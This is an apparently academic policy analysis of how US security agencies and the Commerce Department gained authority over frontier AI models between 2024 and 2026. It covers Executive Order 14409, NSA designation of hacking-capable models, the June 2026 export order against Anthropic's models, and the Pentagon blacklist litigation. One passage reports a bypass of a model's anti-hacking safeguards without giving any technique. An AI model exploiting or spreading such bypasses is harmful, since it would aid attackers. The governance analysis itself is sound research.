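In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

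The NSA already had a part in this arrangement, though it was not in charge. In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which made the Safety Institute the companies' main contact in the government for voluntary testing. It also directed the NSA to develop classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and to coordinate with the institute.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left the testing agreements in place. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs to fit the institute's new role after it became CAISI, and more companies signed agreements in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to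 share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases, though the reviews could affect when and how a model reached the public.

### Commerce and the spy agencies compete

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find obscure software flaws and work out how to exploit them. It had found thousands of such flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the public but shared it with about 150 organizations that defend computer systems.

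Federal agencies got access unevenly. The NSA and CAISI had the model that month, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA is the civilian agency that protects federal networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities protect theirs, so it had an obvious use for a tool that finds flaws. The NSA was using Mythos even though its parent, the Defense Department, had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of the company's models, as Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported.

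In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), which cites The Washington Post for the dispute, adds that the administration's plans seemed to favor the intelligence agencies. The Paris School describes this kind of competition over areas of responsibility. The outcome was not assured, because Commerce had a working program and wanted to keep it.

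President Trump rejected a draft order that would have asked companies for access to their models up to 90 days before release. He rejected it hours before the planned signing because he thought the United States was leading China and did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead". His reason for weakening this security measure was the same rivalry that commissions had cited to justify such measures.

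### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. Section 1 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praises the AI industry and promises not to stifle it, but adds that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations". It does not claim that the nation's survival is at stake, so asking whose rights and duties changed, as Vuori does, is more useful here than looking for dramatic speech acts.

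Section 2 divides the defense of computer networks among several agencies. The Defense Department protects its own systems. CISA issues instructions to civilian agencies and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, which may include the most capable models. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

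Section 3 of the order covers authority over the models themselves. It gives the departments of the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to design a process. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and Commerce (acting through NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, the unit of NIST that had evaluated more than 40 models, so CAISI could contribute only through NIST's consulting role.

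The process begins with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the threshold, which is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order gives the NSA director the final say, but it is unclear over what. It tells the three departments to develop the tests and "determine the threshold", then adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". That could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that one official would set the standard and apply it with no outside expert to catch errors. The *CAISI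 Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, instead describes the director as deciding when the government shares its assessments with developers.

The director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defense officials before making this determination. Neither the Treasury nor Commerce is on that list, although the Treasury helps design the process.

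The rest of the scheme is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model they are building would be covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The text sets no wait between release to the partners and public release, although press reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

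David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led opposition to the 90-day draft, said the shorter period let companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Many developers would presumably spend a month on final tests anyway.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for AI models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a law authorizing it, and that the order invokes none, so this statement gave up less than it might appear to.

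But the NSA can assess a model and designate it whether or not the developer cooperates, and need only share the result "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label has no legal consequences of its own, but it could worry a company's customers and insurers, and the company would have no obvious way to contest a secret test.

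The benchmark may also outlast the voluntary scheme. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order creates a government test for when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. If Congress passed a licensing law, the NSA would already be running the test, and lawmakers would have to take that role from the agency to give it to a civilian regulator.

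### The memorandum and the NSA's request for "all the models"

Three days later Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It mainly aims to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Agencies must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. They must also ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter a system the armed forces rely on, and they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

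Under the memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center, along with the defense and energy departments and the director of national intelligence, must form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' models from theft. The partners may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks on AI systems, improve security at data centers and help companies vet their employees. The NSA and the director of national intelligence must also write standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The deadline for both tasks was October 3.

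The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials, including the heads of the Treasury, the FBI and the government's personnel office, but not to the commerce secretary. It also rescinds Biden's Memorandum 25, which had made Commerce's institute the main contact for AI companies. CAISI still describes itself that way, but on the authority of its own department, which carries less weight than a presidential instruction in a dispute with the NSA.

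Two former officials disagree about how far Trump's approach departs from Biden's. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden routed the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump's approach brings it in-house. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, mainly because both presidents' memoranda emphasize that human commanders remain accountable for how they use AI.

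In this contrast, Nguyen conflates two kinds of testing. The Safety Institute examined models that companies were about to sell to the public. The memorandum covers systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies will use themselves, so they have good reason to test them. It does not give the NSA a say over what a company releases, but it builds habits of cooperation that could matter a great deal. A company that relies on the NSA to screen its staff and guard its data centers may find it awkward to refuse the agency early access to a model.

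In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean, among other things, using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. His remark expresses an ambition and is poor evidence that the NSA has the power to obtain such access.

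The NSA was reportedly using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. So the official who determines which models are dangerous hacking tools also runs an agency that wants to use them. That could tempt the NSA to designate models too broadly, because designation prompts the request for early access. It could also make the agency reluctant to report a flaw that it would rather exploit, though putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse may provide some protection against this.

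Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, during a dispute between the administration and Anthropic over export controls. This shows that the agency did not fully control frontier models.

### An intelligence chief leads the task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Trump named it the Super Intelligence Force, in keeping with an order he had signed the week before directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

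The Super Intelligence Force's three vice chairs are mostly civilians: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sacks advise from outside the government. The press reports name nobody from the Commerce Department. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

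Under its charter, the force must plan for threats that AI poses to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton called AI a national security issue and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He rejected the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September. Here an intelligence official does make a recognizable securitizing move, by presenting the nation as needing protection and a rival's lead as the danger.

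The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to report, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. By early December, it had apparently published no findings.

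The force cannot make rules. It will recommend how agencies can use their existing powers, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the force's focus as using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. But its subjects go well beyond hacking. They include whether companies can control their own models, a question on which an intelligence chief has no special expertise. Securitization theory would predict this sort of spread.

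Clayton may owe the job more to his reputation than to his office. The Senate had confirmed him as intelligence director only in July, and he had spent his career in financial law, including several years as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. One person quoted by Gold called him "hyper-competent and a problem-solver". If Trump wanted a trusted lawyer who knew how to regulate an industry, Clayton would have been a natural choice whatever post he held. It is unclear whether his successor as intelligence director would inherit the task force.

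### Formal authority and influence

An official has formal authority when a law or an order gives that official the decision. Influence is the ability to get someone else to decide as one would like. The two have changed by different amounts since 2024:

| Decision | Who held it in 2024 | Who formally holds it in December 2026 | Influence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies, with voluntary tests by Commerce's institute | Companies, with voluntary tests by CAISI; the Treasury, NSA and CISA develop a classified cyber benchmark | The NSA seeks access to all models |
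| Designation as a high-risk model | Commerce, through a threshold for computing power | The NSA director, for cyber capabilities only | The White House, CISA and defense officials advise the director |
| Choice of early-access partners | The company | The company and the government together, if the company takes part | The government vetted the first users of one OpenAI model |
| Delay of a release | The company | The company, under Executive Order 14409 | The administration has pressed for limited releases |
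| Publication of test results | Companies and Commerce's institute | Companies for their own tests; agencies for theirs, with the benchmark classified | Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings |

Designation is the only decision that moved outright from a civilian department to a security agency, the NSA. Under Biden, a company had to send in reports once its model crossed the threshold. Under Trump, the NSA's designation doesn't legally require the company to do anything.

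The government's influence over release delays and early access has changed more. On June 26, less than four weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI limited access under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The order's voluntary framework, due by August 1, did not yet exist. OpenAI released the models to the public in July.

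Some observers concluded that the government was in effect licensing models without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes this as involuntary preapproval, citing GPT-5.6 and the government's intervention against Fable, an Anthropic model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The two organizations usually disagree about regulation, so their agreement here is more persuasive.

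"Licensing" may imply too orderly a process, because an applicant for a license can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules, which fits the events of June better. The administration also kept the framework unpublished after finishing it in August.

The GPT-5.6 episode is good evidence that companies lost some control to the government. It is weaker evidence that security agencies took control from civilian ones, because the available accounts attribute the pressure to the administration as a whole, and the White House could have exerted the same pressure through a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department.

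### What civilians kept

The Treasury's role is the hardest fact to reconcile with the claim that authority moved to security agencies. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, wrote that the order raised both the NSA and the Treasury to central oversight roles. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the classified benchmark, but the Treasury first for the framework through which companies disclose their models. The Treasury's involvement makes sense because attackers often target banks. Bessent had also met Amodei in April to discuss the government's use of Mythos.

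The Treasury may find it hard to use this position. It has no say in the NSA director's determination and no tradition of testing AI models. According to the Research Service, the Treasury also did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Treasury's role in designing the framework gives it authority, but the framework depends on a label that the NSA controls.

Commerce lost more authority. CAISI still has its agreements with companies and still tests models, but Commerce's part in the new process is advisory, and Budd's letter concerned reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If CAISI cannot publish, it will have less influence over everyone except the officials who read its results in private.

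Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, links the Super Intelligence Force to an agency that can sue companies for deceiving consumers or competing unfairly. If the force ended up relying on consumer protection law, Ferguson would matter more than Clayton, who as director of national intelligence cannot enforce it. This is a reason to judge the force by its recommendations, when they appear, instead of by who chairs it.

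The exemption for open models is also evidence against a simple takeover by security agencies. The White House told developers in August that the testing program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to be "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The administration evidently put commercial ambition ahead of caution. The NSA can test an open model without permission once it is out, but nobody can recall the model by then, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for any others.

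### Why the NSA?

The NSA's technical skill is the simplest explanation. The agency breaks into foreign computers and protects the US government's most sensitive ones, so it knows what a capable attacker can do. Some of that knowledge is secret for good reason, since a published benchmark based on it could show foreign governments which weaknesses in their systems the NSA knows about.

This explains why the NSA should help write the tests, but not why its director should make the determination or why Commerce should drop from main contact to one of several offices the designers consult. Under the 2024 arrangement, the NSA ran classified cyber tests while a civilian institute dealt with the companies. CAISI was also skilled enough that Anthropic gave it Mythos in April, when CISA was still waiting. CAISI is much smaller than the NSA and might have struggled to test every new model, but the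 government could have given it more staff.

The administration's dislike of regulation explains a different part of the outcome. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as an attempt to reconcile an anti-regulatory position with risks too serious to ignore. The voluntary framework, the ban on licensing and the cut from 90 days to 30 reflect that attempt. Officials who had promised to leave the industry alone could present an intervention by the NSA as national defense, whereas a new civilian regulator would have looked like a broken promise. However, the administration could also have avoided regulation by leaving the work with CAISI, which was already testing models by voluntary agreement and did not regulate anyone.

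The cyber danger itself best explains the timing. Commissions had issued warnings for five years and very little authority had shifted, but the order came eight weeks after Mythos appeared. The order's scope also fits the danger fairly well, because it covers only hacking. If the security label alone had caused the change, it would probably have come sooner and reached further.

These measures don't match the cyber threat exactly. The program leaves out open models, which attackers can also use, and the task force has an intelligence chief looking at biosecurity and the general control of AI as well. The Congressional Research Service also sees the order as part of a longer shift from AI safety (such as whether a model acts on human values) to AI security (such as protecting it from attack). That shift began before Mythos, when the administration narrowed CAISI's remit in 2025.

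The danger probably explains why the government acted in June 2026, and the NSA's skill explains why it was involved, but neither required Commerce to lose its role. The best remaining explanations are the dispute over jurisdiction in May and a view within the administration that intelligence agencies should handle hacking by AI. The second is close to what securitization theory predicts, but nobody has published the internal documents that would show the reasons officials gave.

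### Britain and the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, by contrast puts general-purpose models, including frontier models, under the European Commission, the EU's civilian executive. The Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but a commercial model stays under the Commission even if an army also buys it.

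The Commission's powers are stronger than the NSA's. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from an ordinary law, so strict control of frontier models evidently does not require a security agency.

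The comparison is imperfect, though, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Commission has no equivalent of the NSA that could have taken the job. Europe also has few frontier developers of its own. The AI Act may reflect this division of powers as much as a decision to treat AI as an ordinary product.

Britain is a better test because it has powerful intelligence agencies that work closely with the NSA. But its renamed AI Security Institute stayed in the civilian science and technology department. Axios reported that when Anthropic shared Mythos in April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute. The NSA had direct access and was soon competing with the Commerce Department for the lead.

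The same model and similar words therefore led to different arrangements in two close allies, which is evidence that neither the danger nor the security label is enough by itself to move authority. However, the British institute has less authority to contest, because it relies on developers, most of them American, to let it test their models voluntarily. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, US officials could decide which models the British institute can test.

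## How security powers were used against an AI company

The US government used stronger powers against Anthropic in 2026 than any in Executive Order 14409. In February the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out to bar the company from military work. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Either step might be an extraordinary measure in securitization theory's sense. The test is whether officials bypassed an available normal procedure, but it also matters who could appeal and whether the measure ended.

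### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which a smaller group of customers could use. The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

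Export controls are best known for restricting shipments of goods such as missile parts and advanced chips, but they also cover technology. A company can "export" technology without sending it abroad, because giving a foreign national access to it inside the United States is a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

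The order did not apply to American customers, but Anthropic cut them off too. To keep serving them and still comply, it would have had to determine every user's nationality, starting that evening. Few online services know their users' citizenship, and many people reach a model through their employer's software without logging in to the model itself. Anthropic kept its less capable models running.

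The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood from officials that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. A reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given the public abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. Officials who believed this had good reason to act fast and write little about the technique. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," Girnus wrote in a post quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

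Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours probing the safeguards before launch without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can rule out narrow flaws, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

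Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor. The order's scope is easier to judge than the flaw's severity, and it poorly matched the stated danger. An American criminal could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, which already has some of Fable 5's safeguards lifted, so a way around them adds little to its danger. No statute clearly let officials recall a dangerous model, but export law let them keep one from foreigners, which is probably why they used it.

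Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration was willing to export advanced chips to China, yet was now barring Britons from the best American models. He could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery".

The government first let some approved organizations regain access, then withdrew the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Reported lengths for the episode are 18 or 19 days, depending on whether the count ends on June 30 or July 1.

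The export order was not an extraordinary measure by the Copenhagen School's strictest test, because officials used an existing legal power. Vuori asks instead whose rights and duties changed, and by that standard it was extraordinary. On a Friday evening, Anthropic lost the right to offer its main new product, with no hearing and no detailed reasons. Officials also had a milder option, because CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic and could have asked it to fix the flaw while Commerce held the export order in reserve. They may have feared that the technique would spread before the flaw was fixed.

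Anthropic complied and negotiated. An appeal would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control law, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can bring little beyond constitutional claims.

The episode complicates the claim that securitization moves authority to security agencies, because security powers can evidently expand without any security agency holding them. Commerce is a civilian department, and it had lost influence to the NSA only ten days earlier, when Trump signed his executive order. It then used a national security power to take a model off the market, which the NSA director cannot do under that order.

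### How the NSA lost a model it was using

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts learned on a Friday in June that they would lose access to Mythos 5. The order's description of foreign nationals would not cover them, since the NSA employs US citizens, but Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everyone. The agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements.

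The loss of access affected the NSA's tests of the government's own networks. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the agency's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official cited by The Economist's defense editor said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized test of internal networks. The official said the NSA's testers had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders.

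So an order issued on national security grounds took a defensive tool away from a national security agency. Poor coordination is a more likely explanation than a plan by security agencies to gain control of frontier models, because they would presumably have protected their own access first. In April, Axios reported that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security.

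### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

That court case began as a contract dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

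In the fall of 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

The department's main objection was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company's answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Dario Amodei,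 the chief executive, assured the department that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026) defends the government on the same grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The government responded with four measures, which press reports often treat as one:

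| Measure | What it did | Legal basis | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's social media post, February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | None cited in the post | August: unlawful for most agencies to carry out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded | August: unlawful |
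| First "supply chain risk" designation, March 3 | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | A procurement law for military systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | August: unlawful |
| Second designation, March 3 | Excluded Claude from the department's supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | September: upheld, 2 to 1 |

Hegseth's post was the most sweeping of these. It would have required a company that sold boots to the Army to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The designations covered much less, but the label carried a stigma. It usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). No American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

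### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two designations fell under different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first designation and both posts on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27.

Lin found that the justification consisted almost entirely of a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws. But they conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, and the department tests each new version before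 installing it. The government's only remaining claim was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also pointed to an email about the contract that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

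The department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules require. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but in his letters he stated only that none was reasonably available.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the measure while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for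 seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude in its systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

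The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws and measures, but they are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin saw unlawful retaliation in the same dispute in which the appeals court found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That case was still open in November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling.

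The department clearly had a normal procedure available. It could have stopped buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's best answer is that this would not keep Claude out of systems that its contractors build. Lin replied that Michael never raised this problem in his memorandum, and that the ordinary rules for excluding a contractor also restrict subcontracts. Those rules give a company notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion takes effect. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, likewise says the department turned to a rarely used law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

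Anthropic could appeal, but it filed its petition before it had seen the formal determination. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 law gives a company 60 days from notice to petition the appeals court. Anthropic (2026) reported in its brief to that court that it received the determination on March 19, ten days after filing.

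Unlike the June order, the second designation had no end date, and it was still in force after the September ruling. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. A later defense secretary could use the precedent against a company in a very different dispute.

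Hegseth's post is the clearest extraordinary measure of 2026. Claiming to protect American troops, the secretary of defense ordered private companies to boycott another company, which he had no legal authority to do. But a securitizing move also needs an audience, and the courts were an important one. Lin rejected the government's claim, while two of the three appeals judges deferred to a narrower version of it. The boycott order, which most clearly broke the rules, failed, but a part of the government's action that was based on a statute survived.

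The case is weaker evidence about the securitization of AI itself, because officials presented the company as the threat and wanted more access to its technology. If Lin is right about their motives, the case is close to Wæver's warning that people in power can use the security label to gain control of an issue. The department made a defensible judgment about a supplier if the appeals court is right, but it chose a drastic way to act on that judgment.

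### The Defense Production Act

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also said that if Anthropic refused his terms, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, designate the company as essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The Act, which is the source of the DX rating, lets the government require companies to accept defense orders and put them first. The government can also direct where scarce materials and services go, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from them. Biden's reporting rule for large models had used only the power to demand information. Hegseth threatened to go much further by forcing a developer to provide a model for uses the developer considered unsafe.

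Lin took the threat as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The department could answer that relying heavily on one supplier is itself a danger, which it could reduce by either compelling the supplier or replacing it. That answer is reasonable if the supplier is unreliable, but not if it is a suspected saboteur, because no sensible official would force the armed forces to keep using a suspected saboteur's software.

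Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead of carrying out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed it. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defense, because Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. The company could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The government could have replied that limits on use differ from terms such as price and delivery. Congress wrote the Act with steel and machine tools in mind, and manufacturers do not normally restrict how those are used after selling them.

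## What secrecy does to public deliberation about AI

Anthropic's lawsuits made officials explain their actions to judges, and the public rulings discuss an internal memorandum and an email in detail. But the review of new models under Executive Order 14409 has left almost no public record. The White House finished the rules for the review in August 2026 and has shown them only to selected companies. If treating AI as a security matter narrows public deliberation, the effect should be easiest to see in this review.

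AI companies were already secretive, so the relevant comparison is between what outsiders could learn before June 2026 and what they can learn now.

### What is public about the review

The benchmark that measures a model's hacking ability is classified, as the order requires. Outsiders don't know what tasks it contains, what score makes a model a covered frontier model, or which models have reached that score.

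The framework, a separate document from the order, sets out how a company gives the government early access to a model and how "trusted partners" get to use it before the public does. Nothing in the order makes the framework classified. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An unnamed official told Axios that even if documents are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

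Most of what the public knows comes from people who heard about White House meetings and talked to reporters. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework document, gathers these accounts. According to them, the framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could endanger national security, but doesn't clearly define "advanced" or the risk. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model for 30 days in a high-security environment that logs every access. During that time, the developer's employees can use the model only in restricted ways. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported the exemption for open models.

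Secondhand accounts like these leave out a lot. A rule that keeps engineers away from their own model for a month could be a serious burden or a formality, depending on its exceptions, which no outsider has read.

Outsiders know even less about the trusted partners. About 100 organizations reportedly have early access to covered models, according to a declaration by Arthur Rothrock, who runs Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software on frontier models. The government has not published the organizations' names or the selection criteria, and Rothrock does not know whether Legion's competitors are on the list or how to apply. Legion lost access to two Anthropic models in June without warning and has sued the government over it.

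### The halt to CAISI's reports

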